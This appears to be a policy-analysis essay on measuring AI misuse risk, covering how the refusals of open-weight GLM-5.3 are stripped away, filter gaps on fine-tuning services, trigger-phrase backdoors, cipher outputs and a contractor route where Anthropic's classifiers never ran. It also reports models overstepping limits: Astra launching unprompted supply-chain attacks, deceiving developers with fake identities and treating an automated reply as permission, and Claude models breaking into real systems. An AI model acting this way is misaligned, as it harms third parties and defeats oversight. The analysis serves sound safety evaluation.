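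The security firm Irregular also found GLM-5.3 capable, though with a larger gap to the frontier. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports that GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once and refused none of the offensive tasks. GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a separate assessment that was not identical. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that memorised code contributed to about 80% of the successful vulnerability-finding runs that Irregular examined. A model that recalls a published flaw may do much worse on software nobody has studied. Recall can't explain the previously unknown browser flaws found in Anthropic's sessions, but those were a few demonstrations and don't give a success rate.

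There is strong evidence that GLM-5.3 can build some serious exploits and that its refusals are easy to remove. The evidence on how often it would succeed against new targets is weaker, and Anthropic's claim that GLM-5.3 nearly matches Mythos Preview rests on two benchmarks. The scores on those benchmarks may also understate the worst case. Removing refusals is only the first half of what OpenAI did to gpt-oss, and an attacker who also trained GLM-5.3 on exploits might get higher scores.

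### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

Refusal training failed to protect GLM-5.3 because it hid the model's abilities without removing them. Unlike most safeguards, filtering the training data also lowers the raw-model estimate. A helpful-only version of a model trained on filtered data would answer a question about a pathogen, but the answer would be wrong.

Before training, software finds and removes documents about dangerous subjects. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues filtered the data in several stages, using less than 1% as much computing power as training the model. The filters also removed many harmless documents. The resulting 6.9-billion-parameter models did much worse than unfiltered models on questions about biological threats and about as well on unrelated subjects.

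O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the removed knowledge by training the filtered models further on text about biological threats. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of this training, on 300 million tokens (roughly 225 million words). Other researchers' safeguards, which were added after initial training, failed at least ten times sooner.

Collecting that much relevant text and training on it would defeat many lone attackers, but a state laboratory could do it. The models in the study were also far smaller than frontier models. Casper and colleagues consider it unclear whether larger models, or models that learn more from each example, need more extensive filtering. (Casper and O'Brien worked on both papers, so the favourable reading of this evidence comes partly from the people who produced it.)

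Filtering appears to have been much less effective for gpt-oss. OpenAI had removed some hazardous biological material from the training data, but Casper and colleagues cite Wallace and colleagues' study as evidence that this filtering was ineffective, and suggest that the outcome may depend on details of the method. Developers often don't report how much data they removed or how much computing power they used to filter it, so outsiders can't easily tell why one attempt worked and another didn't.

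The evidence Casper and colleagues review suggests that removing an entire scientific field from the training data gives lasting protection, but removing a narrow topic does not, because a model may work out the missing topic from related material that the filter left in. Filtering is also poor at preventing general tendencies that a few examples can teach, such as compliance with harmful requests.

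Filtering would be hardest to apply to the abilities that made GLM-5.3 worrying. To repair a security flaw, a programmer needs to understand how an attacker would use it, so removing everything about attacks would also make the model worse at defence. Casper and colleagues leave open whether filtering can separate attack skills from defence skills.

A filtered model can still use information that somebody gives it, as the models in *Deep Ignorance* did. A raw-model estimate should therefore include both an attempt to retrain the model and an open-book test, in which the model can search the web and read scientific papers. If the model fails only when testers deny it these sources, the filtering has removed knowledge that an attacker could easily supply.

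### When comparable weights are already public

Developers of open models often reply that withholding a model protects no one if attackers can already download an equally capable one. The relevant quantity is then the *marginal risk*, the risk a release adds to what other available models and tools already pose. OpenAI made this kind of argument when it compared gpt-oss with the three Chinese models.

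The reply is correct when the comparable model is available to the same attackers. A closed model doesn't count as available merely because it is more capable. Mythos Preview was at least as good as GLM-5.3 at building exploits, but a criminal couldn't download it. Testers should include what attackers can get from closed products through jailbreaks, and they should measure existing open models after further training and with good tools. If they underestimate the existing models, a new one will seem to add more than it does.

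The strongest open rivals to GLM-5.3 were GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, which was made by the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. In its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI judged GLM-5.2's cyber abilities similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, and it later found Kimi K3 more capable still. On Anthropic's harder benchmark, however, Kimi K3 scored zero and GLM-5.3 scored 4%. The release of GLM-5.3 therefore seems to have added some capability for attackers who want difficult exploits, but attackers with simpler aims could already get much of what they needed from the earlier models.

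Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that the important change came with GLM-5.2. Before it, he writes, attackers who wanted a capable AI agent faced serious obstacles, and afterwards they could run long hacking tasks without anyone watching. If he is right, attackers could already avoid monitoring before GLM-5.3, which then made them more capable.

Tom's Hardware objects that running an altered GLM-5.3 at a useful speed takes enormous computing power, so fewer people can use the model than can download it. Saxe expects criminals to get around this limit by selling access to open models, as they already sell malware and stolen passwords. One group with enough hardware could then serve many customers without it.

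The harm a release adds also depends on how soon a comparable model would appear without it. Suppose a release would lead to 30 extra successful attacks over a year, but another developer would publish an equally capable model four months later anyway. The first release then accounts for about 10 of the 30. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, found that GLM-5.2 trailed the closed frontier in cyber ability by 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. These figures measure the gap between open and closed models, so a developer still has to estimate when the next comparable open model will appear.

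The narrowing gap also changes the risk from theft. RAND points out that how much security a model needs depends partly on whether comparable capabilities are available elsewhere. If open models are four months behind in cybersecurity, someone who steals a frontier model gains roughly a four-month lead in that area. That may be enough for a state planning a specific operation, but it is less useful to a criminal who can wait. The estimate covers only cyber benchmarks, so the lead could be longer for other dangers.

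Marginal comparisons can mislead when developers repeat them with each release. Suppose attackers initially succeed 1% of the time, and each of ten open models adds 0.3 percentage points. With 1,000 attackers, each release adds only 3 successes, so each developer can truthfully say that its model is barely more dangerous than the last. After the tenth release, the success rate is 4%, which means 30 extra successes. Comparing a model with its latest rival helps a developer decide about one release, but measuring the combined increase requires a fixed starting point, such as the 2021 tools in OpenAI's policy.

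An open release will also help defenders. Trusted organisations using Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, and GLM-5.3 found browser flaws that Anthropic's researchers reported to the browser's maintainers. Saxe complains that Anthropic kept Mythos from most defenders while attackers gained open models nearly as good. An open release gives small security teams tools they couldn't otherwise obtain. How much this offsets the harm depends on how quickly people install patches. An attacker can use a new exploit the same day, while a hospital may take months to update its machines.

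## Routes that keep some safeguards and lose others

Some people use a model without going through the public product or having a copy of its weights. A company may pay to fine-tune its own version, or a contractor may be paid to rate the model's answers. On these routes, the developer has removed or weakened some safeguards and kept others. A test of the public product can therefore understate what people can obtain, while an estimate for the model without safeguards can overstate it. The developer needs to find out which safeguards are active on a route before choosing a test.

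### Fine-tuning services

Early fine-tuning services were easy to abuse. In an experiment described in a Stanford HAI (2024) policy brief, researchers paid $0.20 to fine-tune a model through OpenAI's service. This made the model more willing to answer many kinds of harmful requests, including those for bomb-making instructions and malware. The researchers hadn't trained it on those tasks, so they concluded that the tuning had mainly removed its guardrails. They then tried 10 to 100 examples that contained nothing explicitly harmful and taught the model to be more responsive to its user. Moderation tools didn't flag these examples, but training on them also removed the guardrails.

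Developers now check both the training data and the tuned model. Microsoft, which offers OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service, described both checks in its documentation as of March 2025. It scans the customer's examples and stops the training job if it finds harmful content above a set severity. After training, it tests the tuned model for harmful responses before the customer can deploy it.

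Customers of OpenAI's own service have run into similar checks. According to an error message quoted in a forum post, *Public Moderation API Passed, But Fine-Tuning File Still Rejected*, OpenAI's moderation system blocked a user's training file as unsafe. The user had already run every example through OpenAI's public moderation tool, which flagged none. If the account is accurate, an attacker can't rely on the public tool to find out whether a hostile dataset will pass. But Microsoft doesn't charge for a job that fails on harmful data, so an attacker on Azure can try again at little cost.

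Testing the tuned model is a better check than screening the examples, because the test is run on the result of the training. But a customer could train a copy to refuse as usual unless a message contains a certain phrase, and a test with ordinary harmful requests would miss that. The test can also change over time. In another forum post, *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a user reports that a dataset that once produced a passing model later produced a failing one with the same settings. A reply says OpenAI had rolled out an update to prevent this.

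Output filters can still block dangerous answers after fine-tuning removes a model's refusals. The last step in OpenAI's customer guide, *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, is to deploy the tuned model through the company's standard interface, where OpenAI can read and block its answers as it does for other models.

The raw-model estimate is the right figure for a customer who has trained the refusals away and faces no filter for the danger in question. This can happen even if the developer runs filters on every tuned copy, because a filter for biology won't block help with fraud. If a relevant filter does run, the estimate is an upper bound, provided the testers gave the model the kinds of training that the service allows. In the training that the OpenAI guide describes, the customer supplies a program that scores the model's answers, and the service trains the model towards higher scores. This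 can make the model better at a task as well as more willing to do it, so an ordinary helpful-only version may be weaker than the customer's copy.

To measure the actual risk, a red team should use the service as a hostile customer would. It should try to get a dataset past the screening, see whether the tuned copy passes the developer's test, and then attack that copy with its filters on. Suppose 1,000 attackers try this, and getting past all the safeguards raises an attacker's chance of causing harm by 4 percentage points. If 300 get a usable copy past the checks and 100 of those also get past the output filters, the service adds 100 × 4%, or 4 expected successes. Without filters on tuned copies, it would add 12. An estimate based only on the unprotected tuned model would be 40, because it would count all 1,000 attackers.

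When the estimated risk from a model without safeguards is low, most of this testing may be unnecessary. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic lists its fine-tuning protections among the measures for its less capable models. It filters the training data and automatically tests whether the tuned model has become less safe. It switches these tools off in a very small number of low-risk cases involving company personnel. Anthropic considers the risk from these models small even if attackers had full access to them, so it doesn't need these protections to be very strong.

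The published part of the list for its more capable models doesn't mention fine-tuning. OpenAI has also limited supervised fine-tuning to older models. A June 2026 copy of OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* lists GPT-4.1 and its two smaller variants, all from April 2025, as the available models. An assessment of this service therefore has to start with those models, and using a result for Astra would greatly overstate the danger.

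### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Two products with different names can run on the same model. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), a newsletter commentary on Anthropic's August report, quotes the company's description of "the final model that resulted in Fable 5 and Mythos 5". According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Fable 5 is a safeguarded model for customers, while Mythos 5 runs without cyber safeguards and goes to selected partners.

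Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are two different systems. A raw-model estimate for cyberattacks can cover both, but a measurement taken with the filters on can't. If a red team fails to get a working exploit from Fable 5, a Mythos 5 partner might still be able to get one. To estimate the risk from partners, the developer needs to measure the model with the cyber filters off, then estimate how likely a partner is to misuse the access or lose control of it. This resembles the calculation for theft, except that Anthropic can cut off a partner's access.

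Evaluators and some early-access partners also get reduced cyber safeguards, and Anthropic has started to replace the missing safeguards with other protections. In July 2026 it disclosed that Claude models running without these safeguards had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests. It now asks organisations that test pre-release models under these conditions to keep them in a sealed environment, by default without internet access, to state which targets are in scope, and to monitor the model while it works. These measures are mainly meant to contain the model's own actions. They would do much less to stop an evaluator from misusing it, so the choice of evaluator still matters.

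### Which Astra the UK institute tested

OpenAI offers different levels of access to Astra under the same name. Its own tests showed that standard accounts and vetted defenders using Daybreak Blue can get very different results from the model. The UK's AI Security Institute used another configuration when it tested Astra before the public release, with the cyber classifiers switched off. It had also switched them off in a July test of GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI says the purpose in that test was "to measure underlying capability".

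On 28 September, the institute published the results of a simulation that tested whether Astra would attack software outside the scope of its task. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that in 29.2% of runs Astra carried out a complete supply-chain attack, which plants malicious code in software that other people will install. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs, and GPT-5.5 never did. Astra created fake identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews.

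Astra often asked for permission first and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. The institute then changed the instructions to limit the task to a list of local targets, but Astra still occasionally completed an attack on a simulated internet target.

These results apply most directly to people who can use Astra with the cyber classifiers off, such as outside evaluators. A vetted defender's access is closer to this than a standard user's, but how close depends on which filters Daybreak Blue leaves running. For a standard account, the 29.2% is at most an upper bound on how often Astra would complete such an attack in the same simulation. The institute notes that OpenAI's standard safeguards are designed to block this behaviour. Testers would have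 to repeat the simulation with those safeguards on to learn how often they block it.

The result isn't quite a raw-model estimate either, because the institute probably wasn't testing a helpful-only model. Switching off the classifiers leaves any refusals trained into Astra's weights. Nobody had asked Astra to attack these targets, so the 29.2% measures how often it did so unprompted. A user who wanted such an attack might succeed more often. The figure may also be a poor guide to real behavior, because a model that detects signs of a simulation may act differently.

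A later test by the institute is more informative about misuse. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted attack route. The models had to gain administrative control of the part used for research. GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

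The institute had disabled the models' safeguards for this test as well. The network had automated protection but no security staff, and a setup error gave the models more internal access than planned. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, quotes the institute's warning that real attackers would also face the developer's safeguards and monitoring. OpenAI replied that the institute had tested a pre-release version and that the released model has stricter cyber safeguards and requires extra vetting for broader access, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*.

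OpenAI's reply applies to someone with a standard account. It offers little reassurance about a criminal who takes over a vetted defender's account, and none about a thief with the weights. For models as capable as Astra, OpenAI requires safeguards that prevent malicious actors from carrying out complete attacks on hardened targets. Testing whether they do would require a red team to attempt an attack like the one in Zero Energy through each tier, with that tier's safeguards running.

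### Exemptions from Anthropic's biological filters

Anthropic uses classifiers to block dangerous answers about biology and chemistry, but they would also block some customers' legitimate work. A vaccine researcher, for example, may need detailed answers about a dangerous virus. Anthropic vets such customers by hand, then lets them use its models without these classifiers. In February 2026, one large life sciences company could use up to 10,000 of these exemptions, and a few hundred other people also had them.

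The largest exemption covered Claude Gov, a product for the US government that runs on isolated Secret and Top Secret networks. Anthropic said it was willing to serve any number of authorised users there without requiring the classifiers. Millions of Americans hold the relevant clearances. The government vets them and controls where they can use the networks, which gives some protection that an ordinary customer account lacks.

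For an exempted user who intends harm, the raw-model estimate is close to the right figure. The model can still refuse, but Anthropic says widely known jailbreaks can get past the refusals of most current models when no classifiers protect them. The risk then depends mainly on how likely such a person is to have an exemption.

Anthropic considers two ways this could happen. An attacker could pass the vetting or use someone else's exemption, perhaps by stealing an *API key*, the code that lets a program use an account. The company monitors exempted customers' use and watches for leaked keys. It judges such misuse unlikely "though not implausible" and expects to grant more exemptions over time.

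Exempting more accounts makes it more likely that at least one will be stolen. Suppose each account has a 0.01% chance per year of being taken over by someone who wants to misuse it. The chance that this happens to at least one account in a year is about 3% with 300 accounts and about 63% with 10,000. This assumes that the accounts are compromised independently, which is optimistic for employees of one company who may share computer systems. Since November 2025, Anthropic has granted exemptions at large organisations only to individuals who demonstrably need them. Before that, an exemption covered the whole organisation, including people whose work had nothing to do with biology.

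The table lists the layers on each route and the measurement that fits them.

| Route | Removed or weakened | Still in place | What to measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning service | Refusals, depending on the customer's data | Data screening, a test of the tuned model, and output filters if the developer runs them | The tuned model with its filters on; the unprotected tuned model as an upper bound |
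| Fable 5 | No cyber safeguard | Cyber classifiers | The filtered system |
| Mythos 5 | Cyber safeguards | Selection of partners | The model without cyber filters, and the chance that a partner misuses or loses access |
| Astra under Daybreak Blue | Some cyber restrictions | Vetting, and the filters that this tier keeps | The system as configured for this tier |
| Exemption from biological classifiers | Blocking classifiers | Vetting, refusals and monitoring | The raw model, and the chance of a bad or stolen account |
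| Claude Gov | Blocking classifiers | Refusals, clearances and isolated networks | The raw model, and the chance that an authorised user misuses it |

### Eleven months of contractor traffic without filters

When Anthropic rated the risk from known chemical and biological weapons in February 2026, it considered the exemptions but didn't include another large group of people who were using its models without the filters at the time.

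Contractors use Anthropic's human feedback platforms to talk to models and judge their answers so that the company can improve the models. According to The Next Web's account of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, the company first deployed models with the blocking classifiers in May 2025 but did not run the classifiers on any traffic through these platforms until April 2026. About 50,000 people had access and made roughly 133 million exchanges. Most of them could hold open-ended conversations with the models.

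This happened because the contractors' traffic carried a flag meant for internal use. The flag switched off both blocking and logging, so the traffic never reached any of Anthropic's review systems. These two layers should have backed each other up, but because one setting disabled both, any dangerous help the model gave would have gone through unblocked and unreviewed.

The checks on who could join were also weak. Outside vendors vetted the contractors, and Anthropic found that many of the vendors couldn't have screened out even the less sophisticated attackers it plans for. The company wrote that an attacker could probably have got a job with one of these vendors, for example as a red-teamer. Contractors could get the same unfiltered answers as customers with a formal exemption, but Anthropic itself vetted and monitored only the customers.

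To find out whether anyone had misused this access, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 search the raw transcripts from the period, reading everything people had written on the platforms and flagging harmful biological content. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, who used the same infrastructure, and 378 came from red-teaming. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 of the red-teaming transcripts chosen at random.

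They found a handful of conversations that could have had both harmful and legitimate uses, but no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. This fits its view that a novice would need help over weeks or months to make a biological weapon. But the company had admitted in February that it wasn't sure of this, because someone might get a detailed plan in a single session and carry it out without further help.

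The review covered all the traffic, so it is fairly good evidence that open misuse wasn't common. It is weaker evidence about the red-teamers. Their job was to ask for dangerous help, so a malicious request from one of them would have looked like ordinary work, and Anthropic thought an attacker could have got that job. If 4 of the 378 red-teaming transcripts had come from an attacker, a random sample of 30 would have missed all four about 72% of the time, and a reader who did see one might not have recognised it as malicious.

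In a separate case, a few contractors at data-labelling vendors obtained an API key and used Anthropic's models outside their assigned work. Anthropic confirmed this after an outside tip in April 2026. The access lasted several weeks, and for about two of them it included Mythos Preview, then among the company's most capable models, without the blocking biological classifiers. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it. Nobody took the weights, and thezvi considers it unlikely that the contractors were working on biological weapons.

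Anthropic then revised its February rating, and now says the risk from its models at that time was low rather than very low. It writes that the February report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". The company also thinks the discovery makes it more likely it has other gaps of this kind that it doesn't know about. The August report also raised the company's rating for harm caused by its models' own goals from very low to low, but for a different reason.

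Anthropic had rated the risk from its models as a whole without including this route, where the classifiers didn't run. The revision didn't follow from any new weakness in the classifiers, which may have worked as well as Anthropic believed on the routes they covered. The 1,700 hours of red-teaming remain evidence about those routes, but a safeguard assessment doesn't cover routes without the safeguards. Even a small unfiltered route can matter. In the invented example from earlier, an attacker gains 0.2 percentage points from the filtered product and 3 from the raw model, so one attacker with a contractor's job would add as much risk as fifteen who use the product.

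thezvi points out that someone who claims to have got past the classifiers may have found a way around them, with no jailbreak involved. A bounty for jailbreaks won't reliably find such gaps, because the people hunting for it use accounts on which the classifiers are running. To find them, a developer has to list every route to the model, including those its own staff and contractors use, and send requests through each one that the filters ought to block.

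In February, Anthropic described regular tests that send the same prompts through its own servers and those of Amazon and Google to confirm that all three block the same content. Sending one of those prompts from a contractor's account would probably have exposed the gap before the company published its rating.

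## What a capability threshold claims and what a safeguard assessment claims

The gap in the contractor filters raised the risk from Anthropic's models without changing what the models could do. A developer can assess a model's abilities correctly and still misjudge the risk it poses, because the two claims need different evidence.

### The two claims

A model has reached a capability threshold if, without safeguards, it could give a specified kind of actor a specified kind of help. A favourable safeguard assessment is a judgement that the *residual risk*, the risk that remains after safeguards take effect, is acceptable for a particular system and access route.

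The version of Anthropic's policy that took effect in July 2026 contains an example of a capability threshold and of a claim about safeguards. A model reaches the threshold if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background to make and use chemical or biological weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. The policy recommends that a developer with such a model make a strong argument that its safeguards will keep individuals and small teams from becoming significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm by using its products or stealing the weights. The threshold describes what the model can do and doesn't mention products, accounts or filters, while the argument concerns the likelihood of harm through products or stolen weights. Anthropic expects to meet this recommendation itself but doesn't guarantee it, because attackers adapt.

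A safeguard assessment also needs a standard for what is acceptable. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before release. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that it's very unclear how much assurance would be enough. The developer in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* instead uses a numerical limit on expected harm. A developer could set such a limit at roughly the risk that a less capable model would pose without safeguards.

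Neither the capability claim nor the safeguard claim implies or refutes the other. In an invented example, a developer sets its threshold at a gain of 2 percentage points in a novice's chance of carrying out a certain attack, and accepts at most one extra successful attack a year on any route. Without safeguards, model A adds 3 points and model B adds 0.5, so only A has reached the threshold. On each route, 1,000 attackers try, and those who get past the filters get the model's full help.

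| Model | Route | Attackers who get full help | Extra successes a year | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (above the threshold) | Product with strong filters | 10 | 0.3 | Yes |
| A (above the threshold) | Product with weak filters | 500 | 15 | No |
| B (below the threshold) | Product with strong filters | 10 | 0.05 | Yes |
| B (below the threshold) | Open download | 1,000 | 5 | No |

Model B is below the threshold, but it adds more risk as an open download than model A does behind strong filters. The developer could avoid this by lowering the threshold to 0.1 points, since 1,000 attackers with that gain would add one success. To choose that threshold, though, the developer would first have to estimate the risk.

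### Reasons to attach thresholds to models

A developer can test a model before its safeguards exist. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) reported preliminary evidence that Astra might meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. This evidence and a separate security incident made the company's work on monitoring and containing its models throughout training more urgent. Astra wasn't on sale yet, so a threshold that applied only to finished products would have given no warning. OpenAI's policy, as quoted by METR, requires safeguards during development for a model at the Critical level, regardless of the company's release plans.

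A developer can also use one uplift estimate for many products. Suppose it puts the same model into ten products. Repeating a trial as expensive as the $1.9 million laboratory study for each one would cost $19 million. The developer can instead estimate the model's uplift once, with all the tools that any of the products supplies, and then test each product's safeguards. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) proposes reusing the same thresholds and evaluations to decide which users should get which level of access.

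Decisions about securing the weights also require a capability threshold for the model itself. If thresholds applied only to filtered products, a company with excellent filters might never reach one, and its policy would give it no reason to guard the weights more closely.

### What a model threshold leaves out

A capability threshold is only a stand-in for risk. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) considers capability thresholds an effective compromise, but it calls capabilities an indirect proxy and warns that thresholds based on them can miss how people will use a system after release.

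Expert forecasts suggest that the proxy can be loose. Forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* predicted that the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would only double if a repeat of Active Site's laboratory trial found that AI made novices five times as successful. Besides laboratory skill, an attacker needs materials, a motive and a way to avoid being caught.

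A model threshold also does not account for who has access. A model would be on the same side of the threshold whether it was available to twelve vetted chemists on a closed network or to ten million anonymous users. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* criticizes the leading companies' frameworks for specifying what developers must do as capability rises but including little about who may obtain that capability.

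A capability threshold doesn't show what else is available to attackers. OpenAI uses a fixed 2021 baseline, so a new model can reach the threshold even if attackers can already download an equally capable one. It would be true that the new model had reached the threshold, but releasing that model might add very little risk.

Capability thresholds can also distort a company's incentives. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, report Anthropic's argument that its old policy gave it a reason not to declare a threshold crossed, because doing so would trigger very costly safeguards or even a pause. A company would have the same reason to produce a low risk estimate if those consequences depended on the level of risk instead.

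These objections are good reasons not to base a release decision on the threshold alone. They are much weaker against using the threshold as an early warning, because a developer who has been warned can still consider who will have access and what attackers already have.

### A threshold on risk itself

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, discuss a more direct approach. The authors, who work at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), define a risk threshold as a statement of how much risk would be too much. For example, a developer might decide that an AI system must not raise the annual chance of criminals causing $500 million of damage in a cyberattack by more than 1 percentage point. (The figures are invented; the paper leaves both blank.)

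The best argument for this approach is that it limits what people care about. A risk estimate can account for who has access, how well the filters work, what other tools attackers have and how well society can defend itself. A risk limit also lets the developer choose the cheapest effective way to stay within it, whether through stronger filters or fewer users. Other industries already work this way. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, a summary of talks at the AI Action Summit that has the same title as the GovAI paper, cites the American aviation regulator's limit of one in a billion per flight-hour for failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing.

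The main difficulty is estimating the risk. Aviation regulators have long records of flights and well-understood failures, but AI has no comparable history. If the limit on the annual probability of an epidemic were 2%, Righetti's central estimate of about 1% would be within it, but the top of his range, 13%, would be more than six times the limit. A developer could cite the central estimate to justify releasing the model, while a critic could cite the top of the range to oppose the release.

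The Forecasting Research Institute reports that after forecasters saw the results of Active Site's trial and one another's predictions, their estimates of biological risk converged into a notably narrower range. This is encouraging, but the forecasters could agree and still be wrong, and nobody can check their estimates against a record of past attacks.

Someone also has to decide how many expected deaths or how much damage is acceptable, and what to compare the risk with. Comparing a model with competitors' latest models can hide a cumulative increase in risk, as in the earlier example of ten open releases. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* advises against treating this approach as best practice without more analysis and public discussion. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, companies' risk thresholds are often implicit in actions such as restricting access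 or delaying a release, rather than stated explicitly.

Koessler and colleagues recommend using both kinds of threshold. A company would first decide how much risk it accepts, use that to choose its capability thresholds, and rely mainly on those for its decisions until risk estimates improve. This would help with model B in the earlier example, because the company would have to ask how much harm a model just below the threshold could do if anyone could download it. But an error in the risk estimate would then put the capability threshold in the wrong place, and the error might be harder to notice there.

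### A threshold on the product's behaviour

A developer can instead set a limit on what the safeguarded system does. In its December 2025 framework, the AI company xAI (2025) permits deployment only if the system answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted biology and chemistry queries from an internal test set.

This kind of threshold is as easy to check and recheck as any other refusal list, and the developer doesn't have to estimate how many terrorists there are or how patient they are. A company would also find it hard to explain away a result of 3 in 20.

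However, the result depends on which questions the developer asks. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) reports that the model complied with almost none of the harmful requests in its chat test, and with 1% or 2% when users tried jailbreaks. On AgentHarm, which tests whether a model will carry out harmful tasks that take several steps, it complied with 30%. A limit of 1 in 20 would therefore pass the model on the chat tests and fail it on AgentHarm. (xAI's limit applied only to its own biology and chemistry questions.)

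A low rate of answering restricted queries doesn't rule out a successful attack. Suppose a product answers 4% of restricted queries, and an attacker rewords one refused question 50 times. If each attempt has an independent 4% chance of getting an answer, the attacker has about an 87% chance of getting at least one.

The Future of Life Institute found that an earlier version of xAI's limit wasn't tied to any threat scenario or specific safeguard. A blog post, *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, calls the company's thresholds "near-meaningless". That is a little too strong, since a product that answered half of the restricted queries would plainly have a problem, but passing the test is weak evidence of safety. By June 2026 xAI had replaced the numerical limit in its framework with a broader judgement about residual risk.

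Behaviour thresholds are therefore best as a minimum check on each release, and they can't tell a company how well to guard the weights.

### Four errors of inference

A tester can mistake a model's refusal for inability. Suppose a tester asks a hospital's chatbot 200 questions about making toxins, and it refuses to answer any of them. The tester reports that the model lacks dangerous knowledge, so the developer stores the weights on an ordinary company server. But a helpful-only version of the model would answer 150 of the questions correctly, and anyone who stole the weights could soon get the same answers.

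The wording of a policy can lead readers to make this mistake. In Microsoft's framework, as METR quotes it, a model is at the lowest level for weapons of mass destruction if it "does not respond" to queries about such attacks or gives only public information. Read literally, this definition would put a very capable model with good refusal training at the lowest level. Microsoft also promises to draw out a model's full capabilities in testing, so its evaluators may never apply the definition literally, but it would be safer if it referred to a model without refusals.

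A model can cross a capability threshold without making the product built on it dangerous. Suppose a university learns that the model behind its chemistry tutor has crossed a threshold for chemical weapons. Only enrolled students can use the tutor, and in 300 hours of testing a red team got nothing from it that wasn't in the course textbook. The university cancels the contract and switches to a free app that runs a less capable model with no filters. The app's model is below the threshold, but it explains several dangerous steps that the tutor would have withheld. The switch has increased what a malicious student could obtain, because the university compared the models instead of the products.

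A safeguard assessment may not apply to a route it did not test. For example, a developer might thoroughly test its web chat, where an output filter reads every answer before the user sees it, then launch a telephone service with the same model and cite the earlier assessment. The telephone service converts the model's answers to speech without passing them through the filter. Both services have the same name and the same refusal training, but the web chat results don't apply to a caller who knows a jailbreak. Anthropic's assessment had a similar gap because it left out the contractors.

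*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* includes a condition that would prevent this error. The safeguards tested must be a conservative substitute for those in the deployed product, meaning they are no harder to get past. The web chat's filter fails that condition for the telephone service. A developer would also need to check that the attackers on the two routes are comparable.

A safeguard assessment may no longer hold after the developer changes the model or the filters. Suppose a red team finds no reliable jailbreak for a product in March, and in June the developer installs a more capable model without changing the filters. Unlike the old model, the new one can write fluently in a cipher that the user invents. The output filter can't read the cipher, so it lets every answer written in it through. Changing only the filters can also invalidate the result. If the developer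 makes them less sensitive so that nurses get fewer false alarms, some attackers will get through as well.

Safety engineers had this problem long before language models. *An Approach to Maintaining Safety Case Evidence After A System Change* (2014) explains that changing a system can invalidate the evidence or argument for its safety, and that the effect may not be obvious. It proposes recording which evidence supports which claim, so that software can flag the claims a change might affect. In the invented case, the claim that the filter can read the model's answers would rest on tests with the old model, so the software would flag that claim when the model was replaced.

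A full reassessment after every change isn't realistic for a product that changes constantly. The developer in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* updates its model and classifiers every 24 hours with newly found jailbreaks, and its safety case includes a separate claim that the safeguards will stay in place and remain effective.

A developer can also decide in advance what will prompt a new assessment. xAI (2026) describes a full assessment at least once a year and lists four conditions that may prompt smaller tests: an updated model, a serious incident, a new use or integration that materially increases the risk, and any reason to believe that the basis for accepting the risk has materially changed. A change to the filters isn't on the list, although the last condition is broad enough to cover one.

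## How frontier safety policies divide the work

Developers differ in how they combine a capability threshold for the model with a judgement about the system. Anthropic used to attach fixed safeguards to each threshold but stopped doing so in 2026. OpenAI still uses fixed levels, and Astra was the first model to reach the highest one. Google DeepMind keeps its thresholds separate from its safeguards, while Meta and xAI include safeguards in the test a model must pass. The choice matters most for the security of the weights, because a test that includes safeguards can't measure what someone who stole the weights could do with the model without them.

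### Anthropic's fixed standards

In Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, an "AI Safety Level" could describe either a model or the safeguards on it. Version 2.0, published in October 2024, limited the levels to groups of safeguards and introduced Capability Thresholds for the abilities that would require those safeguards.

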